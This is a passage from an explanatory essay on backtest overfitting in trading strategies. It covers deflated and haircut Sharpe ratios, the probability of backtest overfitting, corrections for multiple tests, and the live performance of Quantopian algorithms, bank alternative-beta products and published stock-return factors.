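They tested the method on artificial correlation matrices, generating 1,000 for each setting. Each matrix covered between 20 and 160 strategies that fell into a known number of groups. The method often recovered the right number of groups, with some outliers.

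That test was fairly easy because the groups really existed. If a researcher tries every moving average from 10 to 200 days, the rules become gradually less similar as their lengths diverge, with no natural boundaries between groups. Counting a cluster as one trial also ignores the luck involved in picking its best member. In a cluster of 256 strategies with pairwise correlations of 0.9, the best member's Sharpe ratio would still be about 0.9 standard errors too high.

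The number of trials counted can greatly change the reported DSR. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to 9 clusters and reported a DSR of 0.40 over 179 months. Counting all 2,304 trials as independent would have put it below 0.02. This strategy fails the test with either count, because its monthly Sharpe ratio was only 0.09, which would have given a DSR of about 0.88 even with a single trial.

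López de Prado and Lewis prefer clustering to Harvey and Liu's approach, which assumes one average correlation for all trials. Their preference seems right when a search covers several distinct ideas. For a single grid of similar rules, assuming a constant correlation may be no less accurate.

### Undisclosed trials

An investor can calculate the first four inputs from the winner's returns, but only the researcher knows *N* and V, which describe the search. López de Prado and Lewis say that researchers commonly fail to track these numbers, or hide them, for reasons that range from negligence to fraud. They add that nobody can assess whether a discovery is false without *N* and V.

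Some recent studies log their trials. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) runs every candidate strategy through the same evaluation program, which records each trial automatically. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted 545 trials before testing its main strategies on 139 days of returns. The resulting threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, and none of its strategies came close. *QuantCortex* (2026), by contrast, had an incomplete trial history, so it reports ordinary performance figures with error ranges, which apply only to the strategies in the study.

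A log covers one research team, and it can't include ideas the team dropped after reading about someone else's failure. Sullivan and colleagues had the same problem when testing trading rules on a century of Dow Jones data, and the DSR doesn't solve it.

An investor who doesn't know *N* can still calculate how many trials would make a result unconvincing. The random-price rule fails at four independent trials, where its DSR is already down to 0.93. Its backtest would mean little unless the researcher had been unusually disciplined and run fewer than that. The investor may not need an exact count for a strategy that would still pass after 10,000 trials.

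### The variance of the trials

The variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios, *V*, gets less attention than the number of trials, *N*, but it can matter more. The threshold grows very slowly with *N*, but it doubles when the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios doubles.

The blog post's example is a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, chosen from 100 trials, with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. It sets V at 0.5 in annual terms and gets a DSR of 0.90. If all the trials were worthless and independent, V would be about 0.2, and the DSR would be 0.99. With V at 1, it would be 0.48. (The skewness and kurtosis matter less here. With normal returns and V at 0.5, the DSR would be 0.94.)

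Researchers often have to improvise a value for V. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* uses the theoretical variance for worthless strategies, because most of its logged trials measured something other than a Sharpe ratio. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses the variance across seven versions of a rule for selling shares, the only trials it could run again, and calls this an approximation. A standard deviation estimated from seven independent results is typically off by almost 30%, and the threshold is off by the same proportion. A few extreme results can also distort V, so *What survives honest evaluation?* leaves out strategies it had planted as demonstrations.

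A deeper problem is that the formula assumes every trial is worthless, so that all the variation between them is luck. In a real search, some strategies may be good and others bad. Those real differences increase V, so a good strategy faces a higher threshold when it is tested alongside bad ones. A longer backtest doesn't fix this, because it reduces the variation from luck but not the real differences. Conversely, adding mediocre trials with similar scores lowers V and can lower the threshold.

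Correlation between trials makes their Sharpe ratios more alike, so it lowers *V* as well as the effective number of trials. A researcher who takes *V* from the raw trials and *N* from the clusters therefore corrects for correlation twice. López de Prado and Lewis avoid this by taking both from the clusters.

### Good strategies that fail

A strict test also rejects strategies that work. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, measured how often this happens by planting five profitable strategies among 35 worthless ones. Each simulated search had 322 days of data. One researcher simply picked the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio. Another picked the best one that passed four tests, one of which was a DSR of at least 0.95, and picked nothing if none passed. Zheng repeated each search 400 times:

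| Annual return of the planted strategies | Typical t-statistic | Worthless picks without the tests | Searches in which any strategy passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 59% | 2% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 24% | 5% |
| 40% | 2.9 | 1% | 60% |
| 81% | 5.7 | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, a researcher who ignored the tests would have found a good strategy about three times out of four. The tests prevented every mistake, but only by rejecting nearly every strategy. In the first row, few strategies passed, and 40% of those were worthless. When the planted strategies were strong, picking the best one worked, and the tests only caused the researcher to miss good strategies.

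Zheng also found a case in which the DSR fails completely. In simulations based on real fund prices, each strategy's return was the market's return plus a return of its own, and the market's return varied about three times as much as the strategy's own. When Zheng calculated Sharpe ratios from total returns, the DSR rejected every good strategy, even those with a t-statistic of 4. After Zheng subtracted the market's return, the four tests together picked a good strategy in 98% of those searches. A researcher who used total returns would see no error message and would probably conclude that the strategies were bad.

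López de Prado and Lewis think it is worth it for investors to miss some good strategies in order to avoid bad ones, because investing in a worthless strategy loses money, while missing a good one only means forgoing a gain. Fund managers share in the gains but not the losses, so they already have a strong incentive not to miss good ones. López de Prado and Lewis also reject the common alternative of tolerating a fixed proportion of false discoveries, because investors usually see only the best strategy from a search and can't spread their money across the rest.

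This argument is good for someone choosing one fund but weaker for a firm that runs hundreds of small strategies at once. Such a firm can tolerate some failures, and by Zheng's numbers it would lose a great deal by requiring a DSR of 0.95.

### Allowing for the selection directly

Two papers by the statistician Steven Pav start from the fact that the researcher picked the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio.

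*Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (Pav, 2026) tests whether the chosen strategy is any good, given that it came first. If the strategies are independent, the test only has to account for the winner having beaten the runner-up. The p-value is then the chance that a worthless strategy would score at least as high as the winner, divided by the chance that it would score at least as high as the runner-up. For a winner with a t-statistic of 3, the p-value is 0.009 if the runner-up has a t-statistic of 1, 0.06 if it has 2, and 0.72 if it has 2.9. If the strategies are correlated, the calculation also requires the winner's correlation with each of the others.

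Pav's test limits mistakes about the strategy the investor would actually buy, whereas the Bonferroni correction tests whether *all* the strategies are worthless. If a search includes one good strategy but a worthless one happens to rank first, the Bonferroni correction may correctly reject the idea that all of them are worthless, and the investor will then buy the wrong one. In simulations, the false-positive rate of Pav's test stayed close to the intended level even when returns were not normally distributed. However, the test rarely detects anything when several strategies are about equally good, because the winner then barely beats the runner-up. That seems a serious drawback for backtests, where the runner-up is often the same rule with a slightly different setting.

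An investor may care less about passing a test than about how much to expect from the strategy. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compares several ways to estimate the winner's true Sharpe ratio. One is to subtract the expected best of *N* worthless trials from the observed ratio. Another is the James–Stein estimator, a method from 1961 that pulls the winner toward the average of all the trials:

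estimate = average + s × (best − average)

s = 1 − (k − 2) × (noise variance) / (sum of squared distances from the average), or zero if this is negative

Here *k* is the number of strategies, and *s* is roughly the share of the variation between them that is real. Suppose a researcher tests 100 strategies over four years, which makes the noise variance 0.25. Their annual Sharpe ratios average zero with a variance of 0.5, so about half of the variation is real. If the best ratio is 1.8, the James–Stein estimate is about 0.9. Subtracting 1.27, the expected best ratio among 100 worthless strategies, leaves only about 0.5. The subtraction goes too far because it assumes that all the strategies are equally good, when part of the winner's lead is real.

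Pav simulated searches through 10 to 2,500 strategies and checked how well each method ranked the winners of different searches. For independent strategies, the rank correlation between the estimated and true Sharpe ratios, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.76 for James–Stein, 0.62 for the subtraction, 0.23 for an estimator based on the runner-up calculation and 0.21 for the uncorrected ratios. Pav recommends James–Stein and advises against the subtraction.

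When pairs of strategies had correlations between 0.75 and 0.9, the uncorrected Sharpe ratios gave the most accurate ranking of the winners, with a rank correlation of 0.46 against 0.32 for James–Stein. Strategies that move together share most of their luck, so the one that comes first is more likely to be the best, and there is less selection bias to remove. Pav did not adjust the estimators for correlation, and cautions that the simulated cases may not represent real searches.

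The James–Stein estimate is simple enough to calculate by hand from the number of strategies, the length of the backtest, the best Sharpe ratio, and the average and variance of all the Sharpe ratios. But the average and variance include the strategies that failed, so an investor who sees only the winner can't use this method either.

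## What happened to backtested strategies after launch

Corrections for selection bias predict that the best strategy from a large search will do worse on new data than it did in its backtest. To test this, a researcher needs strategies whose rules stayed the same after the backtest, and their returns from the period that followed. Two large collections provide both: amateur algorithms on the website Quantopian, and trading strategies that investment banks sell to their clients.

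### 888 algorithms on Quantopian

Quantopian, a Boston startup, let anyone write a trading algorithm online and backtest it for free. It ran contests with cash prizes and put the algorithms it liked best into its own hedge fund. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, by the time it closed in 2020 it had about 300,000 users, who had run more than 12 million backtests.

Quantopian stored each algorithm with a time stamp, so its researchers could run the unchanged code on later prices. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, started with 7,152 strategies and kept 888, each with 6 to 12 months of later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained only about 2% of the variation in the later Sharpe ratio. When both periods were in-sample, the Sharpe ratio in one period explained 21% of the variation in the next.

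This is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems. An author who tunes an algorithm on both in-sample periods raises its Sharpe ratio in both, which inflates the 21%. Returns over less than a year are also so noisy that even a backtest that wasn't overfit would predict them poorly.

Suppose the true annual Sharpe ratios of a group of strategies have a standard deviation of 0.5, and none of the strategies is overfitted. True differences between the strategies then account for about 43% of the variation in Sharpe ratios over a three-year backtest and about 16% over nine months of later data, and luck accounts for the rest. The backtested ratios would therefore explain 0.43 × 0.16, or about 7%, of the variation in the later ratios. If the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, the backtested ratios would explain only about 1%. A figure of 2% could therefore come from overfitted strategies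 or from strategies that aren't overfitted but differ little in quality.

Volatility carried over much better. An algorithm's volatility in the backtest explained 67% of the variation in its later volatility, probably in large part because nine months of daily returns are enough to measure volatility to within about 5%.

Wiecki and colleagues also found that strategies with more backtests behind them tended to have a larger shortfall, as expected from selection bias. But the number of backtests explained only about 2% of the variation in the shortfall. A weak link isn't surprising, because the expected best result from *N* worthless trials rises slowly after the first few dozen, and people run some backtests only to check for bugs.

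Counting backtests can also fail to detect overfitting, because someone who picks stocks with hindsight hardly needs to run any. In an online discussion of the paper, the winner of Quantopian's first contest described searching the web for lists of the stocks that had risen most during the backtest period, putting them in the algorithm, and adjusting one setting. The algorithm did very well during the one-month contest and then collapsed.

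A machine-learning model that combined many features of each backtest explained 17% of the variation in later performance among strategies outside its training set. A portfolio based on its predictions also beat one of the strategies with the highest backtested Sharpe ratios. However, no strategy had more than a year of later returns, so the training and test strategies probably traded under much the same market conditions. The model may have partly learned which styles did well that year.

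Thomas Wiecki advised users to run fewer backtests, hold back the most recent six months of data, test on it once at the end, and drop the idea if the result was poor. Testing only once prevents adaptive reuse of the held-out data, but six months is a short test. The standard error of the annualized Sharpe ratio is then about 1.4, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 has about a 24% chance of a negative result, and a worthless strategy has a 50% chance of a positive result. Choosing the strategy that performed best on the held-out data would also bring back selection bias. Over six months, the best of 888 independent worthless strategies would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 4.6.

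Quantopian's fund underperformed and stopped trading at the start of 2020. This is weak evidence about overfitting, because the fund could use only strategies that fit its style, and many of the users' strategies couldn't absorb much money.

### 215 strategies from investment banks

Banks sell "alternative beta" strategies, which follow fixed rules to profit from patterns such as momentum or differences in interest rates between currencies. The bank shows clients a backtest before launching a strategy and usually can't change the rules afterward. In a 2017 paper, Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared the backtests of 215 strategies with their live performance. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. According to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), a summary of an early version of the paper,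 the median Sharpe ratio fell by about three-quarters, from 1.20 in the backtests to 0.31 in live trading.

LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that only 18 of the 215 strategies did at least as well as their backtests, and that 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio after launch. Luck is a poor explanation for these results. If the backtests had been unbiased, about half of the strategies would have beaten them. If every strategy had a true Sharpe ratio of 1.20 and a live record of 4.6 years, only about one of the 215 would have had a negative ratio after launch. With a true ratio of 0.31, about 54 would have, which is close to the 65 observed.

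After launch, the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. This is the study's best evidence of overfitting, because more filters and parameters give a designer more ways to fit past data, while poor market conditions would not obviously hurt complex strategies more. However, complexity is only a proxy for how many versions the banks tried, and nobody outside the banks knows that number.

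The fall came from lower returns, according to Alpha Architect's 2018 summary of the published paper. Some strategies also stopped behaving as their names implied. Equity value strategies aim to profit from cheap stocks, and their returns rose and fell with those of cheap stocks in the backtests but not after launch.

### Other reasons for a shortfall

A strategy can fall well short of its backtest and still be good. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019), in *How should you discount your backtest PnL?*, model a researcher whose strategy works, with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.3 to 0.5. (PnL means profit and loss.) It would take 43 years of data to prove with 99.9% confidence that a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 is better than nothing. The researcher has much less data than that, and an investment committee accepts only strategies with a backtested ratio above 0.7.

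If the backtest reaches the required Sharpe ratio by luck, the researcher submits the strategy unchanged. Otherwise, the researcher makes small changes until it does. Each change in the model reverses the strategy's bets in about 5% of its history, which improves the backtest only by luck and lowers the true Sharpe ratio by 10%. The average accepted backtest then shows about twice the ratio that investors later get, which matches the common practice of cutting backtested ratios in half. A higher requirement increases the exaggeration, so investors who insist on spectacular backtests partly create the problem. The model assumes that no change ever improves the strategy, which seems too pessimistic.

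To check whether the crash of 2008–09 had distorted the bank results, Suhonen and colleagues also compared only the last three years of each backtest with the first three years of live trading. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median fall was still 62%. The article treats this comparison as removing the crash from the data, but 96 of the strategies launched between 2005 and 2009, and most of their three-year windows would include the crash.

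In a newer and larger study, *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) examined 1,726 strategies from ten institutions, launched between 2009 and 2025. The average Sharpe ratio fell from 0.41 in the year before launch to 0.10 in the year after. Because the launches were spread over so many years, one bad market can't easily explain the drop.

Market conditions still affected returns after launch. Liu sorted the strategies into five groups by how well similar strategies had done in the year before launch, compared with their long-run average. In the group where similar strategies had done worst, annual returns, adjusted to 10% volatility, rose by about 0.8 percentage points after launch. In the two groups where they had done best, returns fell by about 3.5 to 4.5 points. Banks choose when to launch, so this may be another kind of selection bias, in which they launch strategies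 after a lucky run for that whole type. Liu found no sign that they timed launches to each strategy's own best months.

Liu concludes that a backtest mainly reflects the market conditions before launch. An extra percentage point of return before launch was associated with 0.137 points more afterward, but only 0.034 points more relative to similar strategies. Part of the difference may arise because the first figure uses returns adjusted for volatility and the second uses unadjusted returns.

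In the same data, each extra point of return before launch went with an extra decline of 0.80 points. In resampled histories where only noise separated the two periods, the figure was still 0.70 to 0.74. Chance would therefore produce most of the tendency for the best performers to fall the most. But it doesn't explain why the average strategy fell, unless the banks had selected strategies with lucky returns before launch.

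Crowding might also explain the decline, since investors who copy a strategy can trade away its profits. But Liu found that the number of similar strategies launched in the same year had almost no effect on the average decline. Counting launches is a crude measure of crowding, though, because it doesn't show how much money followed each strategy. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) found that signs of overfitting predicted the decline of published stock-picking strategies better than signs of crowding did.

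Liu's study left out trading costs, so they don't explain the fall it found. Trading costs matter more for funds. InvestmentNews' *Smart-beta funds don't live up to the backtesting* describes a study of exchange-traded funds that weight stocks by something other than company size. The funds' strategies beat the market by 2.77% a year before listing and trailed it by 0.44% a year afterward, net of fees. Fees would have to exceed 3% a year to explain the whole drop.

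The bank results probably look better than they should because some strategies are missing. Suhonen and colleagues chose their 215 from a database of about 3,000, and banks often withdraw products that fail. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, an article on Risk.net, reports that the Sharpe ratios of retired strategies fell by 90%, compared with 73% for live ones. There were about 300 live strategies and 110 retired ones after near-duplicates were grouped, so the combined fall would be roughly 78%. Besides poor results, banks retired strategies because stricter rules for financial benchmarks made it more expensive to maintain those that had attracted no money.

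Strategies with low Sharpe ratios after launch can still be useful in combination. CXO Advisory describes a later study of 349 bank strategies, including discontinued ones, in which a portfolio of all of them had a ratio of 0.88 before costs from 2008 to 2017. Strategies with individual ratios of about 0.3 can reach that level together if their average correlation is around 0.12. A client who bought just one of them because of its backtest would have earned a much lower return for the risk taken.

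### Estimating the danger before launch

Live results arrive after investors have committed their money. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2015) proposes a measure that researchers can calculate beforehand. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the probability that the strategy with the best in-sample performance will perform worse out-of-sample than the median of all the strategies tried. If PBO is above 50%, that strategy is more likely to land in the bottom half than in the top half. PBO evaluates the practice of picking the winner from a particular set of strategies, unlike the deflated Sharpe ratio, which evaluates a single winning strategy.

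A researcher could estimate this with a single holdout, but Bailey and colleagues consider that unreliable. The researcher often knows what happened in the holdout period, and choosing a different period might reverse the verdict. Their alternative, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, uses every part of the data in both roles:

1. Put the returns of all *N* trials in a table, with one row per date and one column per trial.
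2. Cut the table into an even number of equally long blocks of consecutive dates.
3. List every way of choosing half of the blocks. Four blocks give 6 choices, and 16 blocks give 12,870.
4. For each choice, treat the chosen blocks as in-sample and the others as out-of-sample. Find the trial with the best in-sample Sharpe ratio, then rank it among all the trials on the other half.
5. Calculate the share of splits in which the winner ranks below the median. This is the estimated PBO.

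Bailey and colleagues also convert each rank into a number that shows how far the winner fell. They count ranks from 1 for the worst trial to *N* for the best, set ω = rank/(*N* + 1), and calculate λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)). A negative λ means the winner ranked below the median.

Suppose a researcher tries four strategies, splits the history into four blocks, and ranks the strategies by the sum of their returns. Using this sum instead of the Sharpe ratio keeps the arithmetic simple.

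| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Q | −1% | 4% | 1% | −2% | 2% |
| R | 0% | −2% | 6% | −1% | 3% |
| S | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

If A and B are the in-sample blocks, P wins with 7%. On C and D it makes 3%, behind R's 5% but ahead of the other two, so it ranks second. The full set of splits is:

| In-sample blocks | Winner | Out-of-sample blocks | Winner's return there | Winner's place there | Below the median? |
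|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | P | C, D | 3% | 2nd | no |
| A, C | R | B, D | −3% | 4th | yes |
| A, D | P | B, C | 2% | 3rd | yes |
| B, C | Q | A, D | −3% | 4th | yes |
| B, D | P | A, C | 5% | 2nd | no |
| C, D | R | A, B | −2% | 4th | yes |

The winner falls below the median in four of the six splits, so the PBO is 67%. Yet P did by far the best overall and had no losing block. Most of the failures come from splits in which Q or R did best on the half of the data used for selection. The researcher's real choice would use all four blocks, so it might be better than the PBO suggests. Bailey and colleagues recognize this mismatch and recommend running the test on twice as much data as the real choice uses.

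Bailey and colleagues searched through 8,800 trading rules on random prices. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 55%, close to the 50% expected on average from worthless strategies. They then added a real monthly pattern to a random series by raising returns on the first five days of each month. The best rule had a similar Sharpe ratio, 1.54, but the PBO was only 13%. The method therefore distinguished two backtests that looked about equally good. But Bailey and colleagues also suggest rejecting strategies with a PBO above 5%, which would have meant rejecting the strategy based on the real pattern too.

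The estimate is less precise than thousands of splits make it seem. For 16 blocks, Bailey and colleagues give a margin of error below one percentage point, but their formula treats the splits as independent even though they all reuse the same history. Koshiyama and Firoozye criticize this overlap in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) and point out that the method doesn't fully preserve chronological order. In the example, one split picks a winner on C and D and tests it on the earlier blocks. However, Bailey and colleagues report simulations in which the estimate from one dataset was close to the result from many independent ones.

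A more serious weakness is that the PBO depends on which trials go in the table. Hiding failed trials biases it, and so does adding hopeless ones. If the researcher in the example added four strategies that lost 5% in every block, every winner would finish in the top half of the eight, and the PBO would drop from 67% to zero. When a program searches by improving one strategy step by step, Bailey and colleagues recommend including only the final result of each search. They also warn against using the PBO to guide a search, since the researcher would then overfit the PBO.

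An investor can't tell from even an accurate PBO whether a strategy will make money. If all the strategies are good and perform about equally well, the winner's rank is mostly luck and the PBO is high. If they all lose money but one consistently loses the least, the PBO is low. A strategy that uses leaked information would probably win on both halves of the data, giving a PBO near zero. The method also can't detect a change in the market after the data ends, so it might not have protected clients who bought bank strategies after an unusually good run.

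Those clients couldn't have calculated the PBO anyway without the returns of the other versions the bank had tried. Suhonen and colleagues recommended that banks give clients hypothetical returns for different settings of each strategy, which would supply at least some of the missing data. *What survives honest evaluation?*, by contrast, takes the results for every version from its trial log.

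## Hundreds of published predictors of stock returns

For decades, thousands of academics have searched the same American price and accounting records for predictors of stock returns, much as machine-learning researchers reuse a few popular image benchmarks. Most of the academics' failures were never published, so nobody could list everything they tried, whereas a bank could show its clients every version of a strategy it tested.

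These researchers look for factors, which are variables, such as company size or the ratio of earnings to share price, that help explain why some stocks earn higher average returns than others. To test a factor, a researcher typically ranks stocks by it and builds a long-short portfolio, which buys the stocks at one end of the ranking and bets against those at the other. If the portfolio's average return has a t-statistic above 1.96, the factor is significant at the 5% level.

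*... and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (Harvey, Liu and Zhu, 2014) lists 316 factors from 313 papers. Researchers found about one new factor a year from 1980 to 1991, about five a year from 1991 to 2003, and about 18 a year over the next nine years. The list is certainly incomplete, since it draws mainly on top journals and includes only 63 working papers. It also omits nearly all the factors that people tested and dropped.

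### Three ways to correct p-values

Corrections for multiple tests limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one worthless factor passes. The false discovery rate is the expected share of worthless factors among those that pass. If 100 factors pass and three of them are worthless, the result is acceptable to a researcher who tolerates a false discovery rate of 5%, but not to one who wanted no false discoveries.

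The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the family-wise error rate, and the Benjamini-Hochberg-Yekutieli correction (BHY) limits the false discovery rate. Harvey and Liu illustrate all three with six strategies, five of which would pass at the 5% level if each were the only one tested.

Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/6, or 0.0083.

Holm's method sorts the p-values and starts with the smallest, which must also be below 0.05/6. The next must be below 0.05/5, because if the first strategy is real, only five others could be worthless. The limit keeps rising this way until a strategy fails, and the method discards that strategy and all those after it.

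BHY starts with the largest p-value and works down. The limit for the *k*th smallest p-value is *k* × 0.05/(6 × *c*), where *c* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6, or 2.45. BHY accepts the first strategy whose p-value is no more than its limit, along with every strategy that has a smaller p-value.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | BHY limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
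| 0.0090 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0068 |
| 0.0128 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0102 |
| 0.0135 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0136 |
| 0.0450 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0170 |
| 0.0600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0204 |
| **Strategies accepted** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

BHY accepts the top three strategies, even though each has a p-value above its own limit, because four strategies have p-values of 0.0135 or less. If all six were worthless, we would expect only 6 × 0.0135, or 0.08, of them to do that well by luck, which is 2% of the four. Multiplying by *c* gives just under 5%. This adds a safety margin that keeps the method valid however the tests are correlated. For independent tests, *c* can be 1.

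Harvey and Liu recommend BHY for finance. They think the family-wise error rate suits something like a space mission, where one faulty part can be catastrophic, but that an asset manager can tolerate a few bad strategies among many. López de Prado and Lewis reject this view.

### A t-statistic above 3

Harvey and colleagues applied the three corrections to the published factors. With Bonferroni, the t-statistic a new factor needs rose from 1.96 for the first test to 3.78 by 2012, and they projected it would reach 4.00 by 2032. With BHY, it settled at 2.78 for a false discovery rate of 5%, or 3.39 for 1%. The BHY threshold stays fairly stable because it depends on the proportion of strong results, so testing more factors doesn't necessarily raise it.

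Those thresholds assume that researchers published every test. To allow for the missing ones, Harvey and colleagues used the distribution of published t-statistics to estimate how many weaker results went unpublished. They concluded that 71% of the factors tried were missing, which raised the BHY threshold at 5% from 2.78 to 3.18. They therefore recommend that a new factor have a t-statistic above 3. They say a factor derived from economic theory might deserve a lower threshold, but still one above 2.

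Of 296 published factors that had passed the usual test, 80 failed under BHY at 5%, and 158 failed under Bonferroni. Harvey and colleagues conclude that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". The counts don't justify this conclusion, because a factor that fails a stricter test may still be real, and more than half of the factors fail only under Bonferroni, which they call too stringent.

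Another model in the same paper suggests instead that most discoveries were real. It assumes that some of the factors researchers tried had a true return of zero and that the rest had positive returns of various sizes, and it looks for the mixture that best reproduces the published t-statistics. If factor returns have a typical correlation of 0.2, the model estimates that researchers tried 1,378 factors and that 44% of them, or about 612, were worthless. About 5% of those, or 31, would have passed the usual test by luck. That is about 9% of the model's 353 discoveries, and a t-statistic threshold of 2.27 would lower this false discovery rate to 5%.

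This estimate relies on a guess that half of all results with t-statistics between 1.96 and 2.57 went unpublished. If two-thirds did, the estimate becomes 2,696 factors tried, of which 72% were worthless. Roughly a quarter of the discoveries would then be false, and the threshold would be 2.76. We can't tell from the published results which guess is right. Many of the factors classified as real are too weak to be of much use, since about 70% have a Sharpe ratio below 0.5.

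### Cutting the Sharpe ratio

Instead of halving every backtested Sharpe ratio, Harvey and Liu propose a cut that depends on the evidence:

1. Multiply the annual Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years to get the t-statistic, and convert that to a p-value.
2. Correct the p-value for the number of tests.
3. Find the t-statistic that would have given the corrected p-value in a single test, and divide it by the square root of the number of years.

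The result is the "haircut" Sharpe ratio. If the tests are independent, the corrected p-value is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where *N* is the number of tests. With 20 years of data and 100 independent tests, the haircuts are:

| Backtested Sharpe ratio | t-statistic | Haircut Sharpe ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.2 | 0.02 | 96% |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 0.40 | 47% |
| 1.00 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 1.50 | 6.7 | 1.34 | 11% |

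Harvey and Liu therefore argue that a flat cut of 50% is too lenient for weak strategies and too harsh for strong ones. They also calculate the lowest return that would count as significant. A strategy with 20 years of monthly returns and a volatility of 10% a year needs to earn 4.4% a year if it was the only one tested, and 7.4% under BHY after 300 tests.

The haircut ratio measures the strength of the evidence, though, and people can easily mistake it for a forecast. Cutting every Sharpe ratio by the same percentage works surprisingly well as a forecast. Falck and colleagues rebuilt 72 published factors, dropped the 12 with in-sample Sharpe ratios below 0.3, and compared the Sharpe ratios of the rest before and after publication. A straight line with a slope of 0.57 fitted the results well, so factors typically lost about 43% of their Sharpe ratio whether it had been high or low. Factors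 with t-statistics below 3 kept 44% of their ratio on average and the others kept 59%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These factors had all been published, so they had already survived some scrutiny. A flat cut would probably be much too small for the best result of a large automated search.

### Combining the best signals

Many investment products pick stocks by combining several signals. The MSCI Quality Index, for example, uses return on equity, stable earnings growth and low debt. *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals* (Novy-Marx, 2015) showed that such combinations can have excellent backtests even if every signal is worthless.

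Suppose *k* signals produce uncorrelated returns with the same volatility. A strategy that weights them equally has a t-statistic √k times their average t-statistic. Five such signals, each with an insignificant t-statistic of 1, therefore combine into a strategy with a significant t-statistic of 2.24.

If the signals are real, this is just the benefit of diversification. But researchers usually decide which way to use each signal after looking at the data. For example, the strategy buys stocks with high debt if they did well and avoids them if they did badly. A worthless signal has an average t-statistic of 0, but the average becomes 0.8 once the researcher has chosen the profitable direction. A combination of *k* worthless signals then has an expected t-statistic of about 0.8 × √k, which exceeds 2 with seven signals.

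This bias arises even if the researcher uses every signal tried. A researcher avoids it by committing to a direction in advance, for instance because a theory requires it.

Choosing only the best signals makes the bias much worse. Novy-Marx generated 10,000 sets of random signals and used them to pick real American stocks from 1993 to 2014. A strategy that combined the best three of 20 signals needed a t-statistic of almost 5 to be significant at the 5% level. In a simplified model, this selection was about as biased as picking the best of 1,250 signals. There are 1,140 ways to choose three signals from 20, so the bias is roughly what it would be if the researcher had tried every combination.

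| Signals combined | Signals tried | Equally biased search for one signal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | best of 57 |
| 3 | 20 | best of 1,250 |
| 5 | 50 | best of 900,000 |

Giving more weight to the signals with better backtests increases the bias further, from 1,250 to 1,810 in the second row. Calculating a deflated Sharpe ratio for that strategy with *N* set to 20 would therefore set the threshold much too low. Novy-Marx advises testing each signal separately and combining only those that are convincing on their own.

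A combination that includes no weak signals is also a warning sign. A researcher who weights signals equally gets the best backtest by discarding roughly the worst half, so if a strategy contains only strong signals, the researcher may have tested and discarded many others.

### Returns after publication

Thresholds give only an estimate of how many published factors are false. Data from after the original studies tests the factors more directly and helps separate luck from crowding by investors who read the research.

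In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each one, they bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. They then compared the returns during the original study's sample period, between the end of that period and publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

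If the predictors are pure luck, their returns should vanish as soon as the original sample ends. If they are fair compensation for risk, publication should not change the returns, because investors who learn about the extra return still won't want the extra risk. If they reflect pricing mistakes, the returns should fall once investors learn about the mistakes.

The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original sample. Returns were 26% lower than that between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of luck, because some investors probably saw the research before publication. On that reading, trading by people who learned of the predictor from the research accounts for at least 32 percentage points of the decline.

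Other evidence suggests that investors used the research. After a predictor was published, trading volume rose in the relevant stocks, and investors increased their bets against the stocks with low predicted returns. Returns fell less when the stocks were expensive or risky to trade. The predictor's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of predictors not yet published.

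These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that most published findings are false. If more than half of the predictors had been worthless, and had looked about as good as the rest in the original samples, average returns should have fallen by more than half before publication, but they fell by a quarter.

Falck and colleagues put more weight on overfitting. Factors that took at most two operations to calculate kept 92% of their Sharpe ratio after publication, while more complicated ones kept 43%. Factors also decayed more if a few extreme returns accounted for much of their backtested performance.

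The best predictor of decay was the year of publication. Each later year added about five percentage points to the loss, and the year alone explained about 30% of the variation in decay between factors. This fits both explanations. Researchers may have found most of the real factors early and had to search harder for the rest, but hedge funds grew over the same period and could exploit new research faster.

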